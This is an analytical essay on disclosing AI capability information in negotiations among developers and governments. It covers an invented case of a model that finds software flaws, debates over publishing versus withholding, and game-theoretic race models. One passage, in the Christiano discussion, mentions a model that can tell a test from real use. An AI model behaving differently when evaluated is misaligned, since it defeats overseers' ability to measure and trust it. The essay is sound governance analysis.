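# Confidential and public disclosure of AI capabilities in negotiations among developers and governments

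## What capability information is and who can be told

Capability information is any fact about what an AI system can do. It includes test results, the methods used to get them, and the existence of systems that a developer has not released. The developer knows these facts first, and outsiders may learn them months later or never. This makes it harder for developers or governments to negotiate over slowing, testing or limiting advanced AI, because each side has to judge what the other already has before it can judge what it would lose by accepting a limit.

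Such talks between governments are recent. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

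*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like, because care takes time and the first company to market may gain a lasting advantage. Each would be more careful if it could count on the others to do the same, so they have a reason to negotiate. According to the paper, cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, when they all gain a lot from it and lose a lot without it, when a company that holds back alone loses little, and when a company that cheats gains little. A secret lead affects most of these conditions. A company that suspects a rival of hiding a lead has less reason to trust its competitors and more to fear from holding back.

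The information that parties need depends on what their agreement covers. Parties to a pacing agreement, which limits the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up, need to know roughly how capable each other's best systems are. Testing before release requires a developer to hand a model to someone else for a time. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that required a group led by the National Security Agency to draw up a framework for such testing, with government access for up to thirty days before release.

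Governments that agree to notify each other of AI incidents need a threshold for which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events to them.

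Limits on training depend more on hardware than on capability information. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement under which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade. Governments still need capability information to decide when such a ban is worth its drawbacks.

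### An invented case

Suppose a laboratory has trained but not released a model that is good at finding serious flaws in software. Its testers give the model forty widely used programs, each with a serious flaw they already know about, and the model finds thirty of the flaws. Meanwhile, the laboratory is negotiating a pacing agreement with a foreign rival, and both governments are taking part.

The meaning of the score, thirty out of forty, depends on its context: the test conditions, the uncertainty, the safeguards, the comparison with earlier models and the planned response. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, let it try each program two hundred times and told it which part of the code to search. Under these conditions, the laboratory's previous model found twenty-two. With one attempt and no hint, the new model found six. The laboratory has begun to warn the people who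 maintain the programs.

### What a test measures

The laboratory's exercise is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. Developers usually call such a test a safety evaluation when it concerns dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of large AI companies, defines safety evaluations as measuring "one or more safety-relevant capabilities or behaviors" of a model or system.

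A model's score on such a test depends on elicitation, the work of bringing out its best performance through prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists additional training on the tested skill, several copies of the model working together, and connections to whatever tools help most. The aim is to find what a determined attacker could get out of the model. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that some further improvement is always possible, so nobody can say where elicitation should stop. In the invented case, six and thirty are both honest results for the same model.

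Safeguards also make capabilities harder to judge, because outsiders can usually test only the version that a company sells, which may refuse dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) partly avoided this problem by using multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that models almost never refused them. The results give a lower bound on what a model knows. On a harder, open-ended version, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both reached 70 to 75% accuracy, but o1 complied with only 10 to 15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with half. These models are old, but it is also true of newer ones that two systems with about the same ability can pose quite different risks to the public, and accuracy figures alone don't show the difference.

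### Internal and released systems

Internal capability is what a developer's most advanced unreleased system can do, as opposed to what its public products can do. The gap has at times been wide. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The forum post *How useful is the information you get* says o1 was kept secret for ten months, though its author thinks companies now release models fairly soon after finishing them.

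*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what laboratories would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the twenty people who gave a clear view, half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One expected companies to sell cheaper, weaker copies and keep the original. The sample is small, but it suggests that public products may become a poorer guide to what a laboratory has.

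Governments are not much better placed than the public to learn about companies' internal AI systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, and that the oversight that would force companies to tell them depends on regulators already knowing. So in the invented case, the other parties to the pacing talks would probably judge the laboratory by its older public model.

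### Six things a developer can disclose

A laboratory could disclose only that a capability exists, for example that it has a model which finds serious software flaws. A rival then learns that the goal is within reach and can put money and people into it with less doubt. The statement is also hard to take back. Barnett notes that once other states know of a model, a developer may be unable to prove to them that it has deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. An offer to destroy the model in exchange for concessions would therefore be worth little.

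A test score gives a rival an idea of how far ahead or behind it is. If the rival runs a similar test, it can compare "thirty out of forty" with its own results and change its schedule accordingly. It does not learn from the score how to close the gap.

The elicitation method is the full procedure, including the prompts, the tools and the way of sorting two hundred attempts, while context includes a summary of how hard the testers tried. A rival could apply the method to a model it already owns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a technique discovered after a model's release can show that it had too few safeguards. Publishing the method may therefore make existing systems more dangerous without anyone training a new one.

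A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model without training it. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards, and the weights of the top openly available models come to about one terabyte. A recipient can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

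The training method helps a rival build the next model as well as the current one, whereas the weights give it only the current one. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 30,000 chips today would need between 500 and 10,000 a year from now. The range is very wide and describes the progress of the whole field, so one laboratory's method would account for only part of it. Even a partial gain matters under an agreement that caps computing power, because it lets a party do more within the cap.

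Plans for further development include the dates of the next training run, its size and the capabilities the developer expects from it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, sees large public benefits in announcing such plans because testers, police and schools could prepare, but accepts that competitors might reschedule their own releases to beat the announced dates. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, have a similar worry that a company that visibly moves its computing power to internal research may lead others to do the same.

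For a pacing agreement, plans can matter more than current capability scores. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model of restraint between a leading and a following country. In the model, a country can keep the same visible lead and still lose the time it would need to act on a rival's secret advance. Comparing the two countries' current abilities would not reveal this loss.

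### Who can be told

Confidential disclosure gives capability information to named recipients who agree not to pass it on, while publication makes it available to anyone. Possible recipients range from a single trusted tester to the general public, and they want the information for different purposes.

An independent evaluator wants to check a developer's capability information. The best-known is METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI. Charnock and colleagues report that four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine the strongest models they were using internally, so that it could assess the risks across all four companies. An evaluator is the easiest outsider for a developer to tell because it has no competing product and no military, but it also has no power to act on what it finds.

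The developer's own government does have that power. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) would give it more information than any other recipient, including details of current training runs and data centre locations, provided it can keep secrets, understand what it reads and act impartially. They also suggest telling only some agencies about the most dangerous abilities. In the invented case, choosing which agencies to tell is a serious decision because one may want to repair the flaws and another may want to use them.

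Allied governments are the next group that can be told, usually through the developer's own government. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American testing institutes should share with their partners abroad, and treats results, forecasts and detailed testing methods as separate decisions. Sharing results may build trust between the institutes but damage their relations with the developers who gave them access.

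Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share some information with rivals, but only with those that contribute information themselves. Rivals would learn about risks, harms and safeguards, and only governments would learn how the model was made. Under their list for cybersecurity, which covers the invented case, evidence that a system can discover software vulnerabilities goes to other developers as well as to government, while details of training hardware stay with government. A narrower arrangement already operates. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information on "capabilities of concern", including offensive cyber abilities, and to use it only for safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

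A rival government is the hardest recipient to plan for, because it may be both a party to the agreement and a target of the capability. Barnett still recommends that the United States and China exchange data-centre locations and updates on internal capabilities, to build trust and so that each can tell when the other is nearing something dangerous.

Capability information can also go to the public. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, wants companies to disclose capabilities soon after noticing them, so that society has more time to prepare. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes much further and would make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public at once.

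The table applies this to the invented laboratory. It leaves out weights and training methods, which few people propose sharing with a rival during a negotiation.

| Recipient | With the bare score | With the score and its context | With the elicitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | Can ask for access, but cannot tell a strong model from a generous test | Can judge how much the test supports and design a better one | Can repeat the test and look for a higher score |
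| Own government | Can raise an alarm or demand a halt without knowing what is at risk | Can help with repairs and set terms for release | Can test other models at home, or use the technique in its own cyber operations |
| Allied government | Can press for access | Can prepare its defences before release | Can test models in its own market, and becomes one more place from which the method may leak |
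| Rival developer | Can shift people and chips to catch up | Can see that the previous model found twenty-two, and plan safeguards for its own | Can draw more of the same ability out of a model it already has |
| Rival government | Can assume the worst and reject a limit that would fix its disadvantage in place | Can weigh a moderate advance against the terms on offer | Can hunt for flaws in foreign software with its own models |
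| Public | Can demand action, while attackers learn what is possible | Can prepare, and outside experts can criticise the test | Can repeat the work, attackers included |

Context helps nearly every recipient respond sensibly and gives a rival little to copy. The method is useful to evaluators and attackers for the same reason. Context can also cause more alarm. If the model had found thirty flaws on its first attempt without hints, a full account would have alarmed the other side more than the number alone did.

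People disagree about whether the laboratory should publish the information, share it in confidence with a few recipients, or tell its rivals nothing. The choice depends partly on whether the foreign rival would slow down or speed up on learning of the model, why it should believe a private account, and how it could check that account without relying on the laboratory's word. It also depends on whether companies and governments that received such information in confidence kept it to themselves and did anything useful with it. Other considerations are how likely a bare score is to provoke a ban or a crash programme that the full facts would not justify, and how many months rivals would need to find the same flaws without being told anything. If the laboratory opened the model, or the facts about it, to one group after another, a further question is whether the delay would give maintainers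 enough time to repair the software.

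## The cases for publishing, for sharing in confidence and for withholding

The dispute over disclosure is mainly about test results and their context, the existence of unreleased systems, and plans for further development. A developer can disclose what its model does without releasing the model. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness about capabilities separately from openness about source code, algorithms and safety techniques because their effects differ.

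### The case for publishing

Advocates of publication want developers to tell everyone what their best systems can do, including systems that they use only internally. Their case has five premises:

1. Companies and governments take too few precautions because they underestimate what AI systems can do.
2. Publication teaches outsiders more than it teaches rival developers, who already understand the technology well.
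3. Rivals are already racing nearly as fast as they can, so news of a capability speeds them up only a little.
4. Outside critics find mistakes that a small secret group would overlook or defend.
5. Secrecy gives a few people great power and leaves nobody able to check how they use it.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped set up the evaluation group that later became METR, wrote in 2023 about language model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. He argued that evaluators should share their test tasks, the results for particular agents, and accounts of what the agents did well and badly. He would also accept some leakage of agent design, since a full description of a test often reveals part of the design.

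Christiano argued that how much a company spends on guarding a model depends on how much harm it thinks a thief could do with it, so a company that underrates its model will guard it too lightly. Even a careful company can go wrong if it assumes, for example, that its model cannot tell a test from real use. He also argued that governments respond to AI mainly according to what it can do, unless an accident forces them to act. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

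He accepted that publication could speed up AI development, since people who learn that models are better than they thought may invest more, and researchers who read about a model's weaknesses may fix them sooner. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing are five to ten times as large as this downside. The people most eager to build bigger models are already limited by shortages of chips, money and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would not speed them up much.

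He also thought that early investment uses up the easy improvements and so slows later progress. He guessed that bringing progress on agents forward by a day now would slow later progress by half a day, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 of a day plausible. A day of safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers could then study systems close to the ones that worry them. On these figures, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now. If later progress did not slow at all, the whole day would be lost, while a slowdown of 0.9 of a day would produce a net gain worth 0.8 of a present day. The half-day guess assumed that companies were spending far less on agents than on training larger models, and it would be too high wherever that has changed.

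The argument about outside critics predates modern AI. In *The Weapon of Openness*, the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) applied it to military technology in peacetime. He granted that openness also informs adversaries, but he believed that a democracy gains more from it than they do. Technical progress depends on people proposing unexpected ideas and on other people finding the errors. Engineers easily correct errors that embarrass nobody, but Kantrowitz called other errors "cherished" because powerful people have staked money or reputation on them. Critics attack these errors in journals and at meetings when science is open, whereas in a secret project the dispute becomes a contest of political strength and the error may survive.

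Kantrowitz also held that secrecy corrupts organisations over time. Officials use it to hide waste or to get the better of a rival agency, their colleagues see that it works, and the habit spreads. Because it spreads slowly, he thought a new organisation could use secrecy well for a short time in an emergency, as American scientists did in the Second World War. People who want AI laboratories to keep their results secret could invoke this exception, since they often regard the present competition as an emergency. His argument still counts against secrecy that lasts for many years. However, he gave few examples, and private companies routinely develop products in secret without the decay he predicted for governments.

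As a remedy, he proposed funding open research on the same questions as the secret projects, carried out by people with no access to the secrets. On missile defence, he would have kept the design of a decoy warhead secret but published the basic science of telling decoys from real warheads, so that outsiders could judge whether the defence would work. The laboratory in the invented case could similarly publish the score of thirty out of forty with the full test conditions, and keep back the list of unrepaired flaws.

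Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, applies the case for openness to today's companies. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness would make the race worse. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and he expects the Chinese government to find out about American systems anyway. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If AI follows that pattern, secrecy will mainly keep information from the developer's own public, while a few dozen people decide whether the most powerful systems are safe.

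Kokotajlo proposes that companies commit in advance to a set of disclosures. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, and publish a safety case, a documented argument that its systems do not endanger the public. Employees could openly criticise the safety case without permission. He thinks these measures would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem, though he says he is not confident in the overall view and is even less sure of the particular policies.

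Critics can answer that disclosure also reaches audiences beyond the leading laboratories. The leaders may be close to their limits, but investors deciding whether to fund another competitor and governments that have yet to make AI a priority can still do more, and proof that a capability exists could bring them into the race. Cases of spying are also a better guide to what rival states know about each other than to what rival companies know. Two American laboratories may well know less about each other's internal models than Soviet intelligence knew about the bomb.

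Christiano's estimated ratio of five or ten to one also depends on governments responding mostly with caution. He counts it as a benefit that governments react more strongly to capability information than developers do, but if a government reacted to an alarming result with a crash programme, the same sensitivity would increase the harm from publishing.

### The case for sharing in confidence and publishing later

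On this view, the laboratory should tell a few named recipients now, including the rival's negotiators, and tell the public at a later date. The premises are:

1. Rivals cannot agree on limits, or on when to apply them, without knowing roughly how capable each other's systems are.
2. Negotiators who bargain in front of an audience concede less than they privately think sensible.
3. A small group can receive a result with its full context, and act on it, before attackers and new competitors hear of it.
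4. Recipients can check enough of what they hear to rely on it, and will keep it to themselves.
5. Later publication lets the public judge what the negotiators did.

The first premise underlies Barnett's proposal that the United States and China regularly update each other on internal capabilities. He wants governments to be able to stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, but nobody knows how to predict how capable a system will be after training, or how to measure whether it is good enough to start building dangerous successors by itself. A government might discover only afterwards that it had passed the point of no return. Regular updates would make that less likely.

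Each government would first have to find out what its own companies have. Barnett would require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware to their government, and would protect employees who expose wrongdoing. As further options, he lists outside audits, staff interviews and permanent on-site inspectors, on the model of American nuclear regulation. He gives much less detail about the exchange with China, and does not specify which officials would receive the updates, whether they would have to keep them secret or whether the public would ever see them. Anyone who wants the exchange to be confidential at first and public later has to add those terms and defend them separately.

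The defence of secrecy draws on research about negotiation. In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage used game theory to compare public and closed-door bargaining. A negotiator usually knows more than the public about whether a concession is worth making, so the public cannot tell whether a concession reflects good judgement or disloyalty. A negotiator who wants to look loyal therefore has a reason to take a hard line in public, even when a compromise would serve the public better. Behind closed doors, a hard line does not make the negotiator look more loyal to the public, so the negotiator is freer to say what would be acceptable. However, a disloyal negotiator can also give more away unseen.

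Fingleton and Raith reached a similar result from a different starting point in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*. In their model, the people a negotiator represents are unsure how skilled the negotiator is at reading the other side. Less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled if those people can watch the whole process. This incentive is weaker when only the final outcome is visible.

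Closed talks can let both sides explore terms that neither would dare to propose in public. Suppose the invented laboratory's government privately decides it could accept a cap at roughly its present level of capability, because the rival would have to stop there too. In open talks, domestic opponents could accuse it of throwing away a lead, and each official would be safer demanding an exemption from the cap. In closed talks, an official could suggest the cap and drop the idea if the rival responded badly.

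These models concern secret talks, though, and governments can hold secret talks about published facts. The laboratory could announce its score publicly while the governments bargained in private over how to respond. Supporters of confidential disclosure therefore also need to show that publishing the facts would bring the posturing back. This claim is plausible when the facts show who is ahead. A public that knew its country had a nine-month lead would know what the country gave up by accepting a cap, even if it never saw the talks. The claim is less plausible for facts that reveal little about the balance between the parties, such as the failure of a safeguard in testing.

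A third party might also reduce how much the two sides have to tell each other. Bostrom mentions that a trusted neutral body could monitor progress at several organisations and help them coordinate at important moments. In the invented case, such a body could run the same forty-program test on both parties' models and tell them only whether the gap was large or small. Negotiators could then discuss a cap without either laboratory describing its model in detail. Both sides would have to trust the body to do its work competently and to keep what it learned confidential.

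The laboratory would also have to choose when to publish later. It could promise to do so once maintainers have repaired the flaws, once the parties sign an agreement, or after a set number of months. Waiting for an agreement gives anyone who benefits from secrecy a reason to prolong the talks. Waiting for repairs has a clearer purpose, but a single neglected program could hold up the whole release. A fixed date is the hardest to evade, though it may fall at a bad moment in the talks. Kantrowitz's account of how secrecy spreads through an organisation is a reason to set a date at the start.

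An opponent of confidential disclosure would reply that private negotiations tend to benefit the people who take part in them. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports a laboratory experiment in which people could communicate both publicly and privately while they bargained. When participants had to compete with one another, they used the private channels to seek favours from whoever held power and to strike back-room deals. When the experimenters required all communication to be public, competition fell and participants shared the gains more equally. Participants who did not have to compete chose to communicate openly without being required to.

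Talks about AI are highly competitive. Two governments and their leading companies could privately agree on a cap just above what those companies already have, protecting them from smaller firms and other countries. Publication a year later would expose the deal, but probably too late to change it. The experiment gives this worry only limited support, because its participants were dividing gains among themselves and had no shared danger to avert. Still, supporters of confidential talks have to explain who would represent those excluded. The confidential group could include an independent evaluator or a few legislators, though each added recipient makes a leak more likely.

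### The case for withholding

People who would tell rivals nothing do not have to oppose all openness. They can publish safety techniques, which Bostrom considers clearly good to share as long as the sharing does not reveal much else. Their case against disclosing capabilities to a rival rests on these premises:

1. A developer can stop to make its system safe only if it is far enough ahead.
2. Telling rivals what its system can do shortens that lead.
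3. A party gets better terms when its rival is unsure how strong it is.
4. The party in the lead will spend its lead on safety and will not abuse the power that it gains.
5. Rivals cannot soon learn the same facts in some other way.

Bostrom illustrates the value of a lead with a hypothetical developer that has a fully working advanced AI but needs another six months to design, build and test the means to control it. If the developer has a year's lead, it can do this work and still be first, but if it has only a month's lead, a less careful competitor would overtake it. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

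A lead also allows a developer to accept a worse product for the sake of safety. If the safe version of a system ran a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one, a developer in a close race could not choose it without falling behind, but a developer with a large lead could use it for a while and look for a better method. During that time it might also persuade other countries to join an agreement that prevents anyone from using the unsafe version.

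Most of this argument concerns sharing algorithms and source code, which lets everyone reach a similar level. Bostrom is less sure about capabilities. He calls the effect of openness about them "mixed" because it helps society prepare and supervise developers, but in at least one formal model of an AI race it makes the race more dangerous, even if it reveals nothing about design. It might also make it easier for a government to see when to take over a leading project, which could be good or bad depending on the government. Bostrom's account of why leads matter therefore supports the case for withholding, but he does not endorse that conclusion.

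How much disclosure harms a developer also depends on when it happens. Bostrom points out that information released long before the final stage of development would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm to a later lead. A developer could thus be open at first and disclose less as its systems became more dangerous. But rivals would expect the change. A policy of openness that a developer can drop at any time gives them no assurance that they will share in the benefits, and so gives them less reason to slow down.

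The bargaining argument for secrecy comes from a model of war. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) consider two states that begin with no secrets from each other, invest in military capacity, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about exactly how strong it has become, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

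An invented example shows how this can happen. Country A and country B dispute territory worth 100 points, and a war costs each of them 10. Country A can arm in secret for 15 points, which raises its chance of winning a war from 30% to 60%. Before counting the cost of arming, war is worth 20 points to A if it has not armed (30 minus 10) and 50 if it has (60 minus 10). Country B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

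If B were certain that A had armed, it would offer 50. But then A would do better not to arm, since it would save 15 points and still collect the 50. If B were certain that A had not armed, it would offer only 20, and A would do better to arm, refuse the offer and fight, which would leave it with 35. So B cannot be certain either way. In the stable outcome, A arms 60% of the time and B offers 50 half the time. War breaks out whenever A has armed and B offers only 20, which happens in 30% of cases.

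An unarmed A does better by hiding its weakness, because it gets 35 on average if B cannot see that it is unarmed and only 20 if B can. An armed A gets 35 either way, after paying for its weapons, so it gains nothing by proving its strength. In talks about AI, arming corresponds to building a powerful model, and war corresponds to the talks breaking down and unrestrained competition following. A laboratory that others overrate can expect better terms if it does not disclose its capabilities.

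A laboratory that is ahead wants secrecy to keep its lead, but in the bargaining example most of the benefit of secrecy goes to a laboratory that is weaker than its rivals fear. Both reasons can apply to the same laboratory only if it is ahead by less than its rivals think. Otherwise its negotiators have to decide which reason matters more, because a strong party that is worried that talks will break down may want the other side to know its strength.

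The most ambitious use of a lead in AI is a national project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a plan in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development worldwide. They based it on earlier writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They grant that a single project could impose safeguards centrally and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. A supporter would add that some country will build advanced AI first, and that it should be one with courts, elections and a free press.

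Barnett and Scher reject the plan because too many things would have to go right. The United States would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its systems from spreading, avoid a war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, and build AI that does what its makers intend. It would then have to turn its technical advantage into a decisive one without anybody using the project to seize power at home. Secrecy about capabilities helps the country stay ahead and keep its systems from spreading, but perhaps doesn't help with any of the other conditions. It could make a seizure of power harder to prevent, because fewer people would know what the project's leaders were able to do.

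The national project would also need information from abroad. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead as an open research question. A government that does not know how far ahead it is cannot tell whether it could pause for six months without losing its lead. If both sides withhold what they know, the leader may keep racing against a rival that is much further behind than the leader fears.

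The most obvious objection to withholding is that secrecy can provoke the attack that the leader wants to avoid. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a summary of work with Alexandre Debs, Monteiro starts from the premise that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments. He argues that if rivals could see such an investment perfectly, they would attack before it took effect. Knowing this, the state would not invest, and there would be no war. A preventive war therefore requires that rivals be uncertain about what the state is building. Similarly, Barnett and Scher think that countries can stably hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage only if each can see a good deal of what the others are doing.

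The example of the two countries also supports the reply. If B could always see whether A had armed, A would arm, accept an offer of 50 and keep 35, with no risk of war. A also gets 35 on average under secrecy, so it loses nothing by promising to be open before it decides whether to arm. It is tempted to hide only afterwards, if it has not armed. This suggests that parties should agree on disclosure before they know who will be ahead.

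Supporters of withholding can fairly object that nobody will ever have complete information about an AI project. A rival that learned of one impressive test result, but not how the developer meant to use the model, might become more frightened without becoming better informed. Peace in the Debs and Monteiro model also depends on a credible threat to attack, which is an uncomfortable basis for an agreement. A government that thinks it can reach a decisive lead unseen may prefer to risk discovery.

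### The questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about who ought to decide, and evidence cannot settle that question. Bostrom describes some people who fear that a broad public debate would be more heated than informative, and who point to Europe's arguments over genetically modified crops. He contrasts them with people who think the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, executives and officials. The first group will lean towards confidential disclosure and the second towards publication, even if they agree about all the likely effects.

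Most of the other disagreements are about facts, and the table lists them with the answer each view depends on. One unfavourable answer need not defeat a view, but some answers matter more than others. Publication is much less appealing if news of a capability makes rivals race much faster, confidential sharing fails if nobody can believe what they are told in private, and withholding has little point if rivals find out within weeks.

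| Question | Publishing needs | Sharing in confidence needs | Withholding needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a party race faster when it learns what a rival can do? | Hardly, because it is already racing hard | Not if it also learns the context and has talks under way | Yes, by enough to cost the leader its chance to pause |
| Can a rival believe a private claim? | Not reliably, so claims need public scrutiny | Yes, with checks that do not expose weights or methods | No, so a private claim gives facts away and buys no trust |
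| Do governments handle confidential reports well? | No, they ignore them or act on them without scrutiny | Yes, they keep them secret and act in time | No, they leak them or let rivals steal them |
| Have rivals gained from telling each other sensitive facts? | Yes, but the public could have known the same facts without harm | Yes, even when they distrusted each other | Rarely, or only the weaker side gained |
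| Does a bare result lead to overreaction? | Seldom, or only until the developer publishes the context | Often among the public, seldom among informed recipients | Often, even among informed recipients |
| How long can a developer keep a capability secret from rivals? | Not long, so secrecy gains little | Long enough to finish the talks and repair the flaws | Long enough to complete the safety work |
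| Does staged release protect people? | No better than an immediate public warning | Yes, because early recipients prepare before attackers learn | Only if the early stages tell rivals nothing useful |

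## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

Advocates of publishing AI capabilities and advocates of withholding them disagree about whether learning of a rival's capability speeds up a race. Nobody can settle this by experimenting on real AI developers, so economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races in which competitors either know or do not know how capable the others are. Three of these models are closely relevant to disclosure. Their results differ, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about luck and about whether competitors can react to each other.

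### When the better performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing how fast it could go without precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

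A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two laboratories know each other's capability, and that one is ahead by some gap. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it has to work out what would tempt the laggard. The laggard can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety. Or it can undercut the leader by taking fewer precautions. To draw level in performance, it must set its safety below the leader's by the whole gap, so winning in this way is worth the leader's safety − the gap. The laggard is indifferent when the two are equal:

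leader's safety − gap = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

This simplifies to:

leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader takes full precautions whenever the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With enmity 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.2, and its expected payoff would be higher than the 0.15 it would get by losing. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Comparing results therefore makes the race safer if the two laboratories turn out to be far apart, and more dangerous if they turn out to be close.

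Before they compare results, they do not know which it will be. Armstrong and colleagues therefore averaged the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, treating every value from 0 up to some maximum as equally likely. A high maximum means that capability counts for more than cutting corners. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

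| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The paper is best known for concluding that information makes the race more dangerous. Much of the support for this comes from the column in which teams know nothing. The paper, written in 2013, described real AI researchers as close to this condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A laboratory that has trained and tested a model knows much about its own position, and no disclosure policy can take that knowledge away. A disclosure decision moves competitors between the last two columns, where the effect can go either way.

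Those columns differ because of which teams cut corners. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low, but a weak team wins only when every other team is weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. When teams know each other's capability, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. Close finishes are more common than races in which every team is weak.

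### When luck plays a part

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the better performer always wins. Research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. They kept the other ingredients and applied them to two states, each with this expected payoff:

(own safety × own chance of winning) + (1 − enmity) × (rival's safety × rival's chance of winning)

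The chance of winning follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as a state's lead in performance grows:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, however well it performs. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and more than 99% when m is 50. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the better performer always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

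If two states know they are equally capable and luck plays no part, both choose a safety level of zero and disaster is certain. With luck, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by m ÷ 4 times the size of the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth enmity × safety. But half the time the state would have won anyway, and the cut only makes its winning system less safe. The gain and loss balance when safety is 2 ÷ (m × enmity), again with a ceiling of 1. With enmity 0.5, both states take full precautions if m is 4 or less, but they choose a safety level of 0.4 if m is 10 and 0.04 if m is 100. So learning that they are equal, which is the worst possible news in the older model, does no harm when luck matters enough.

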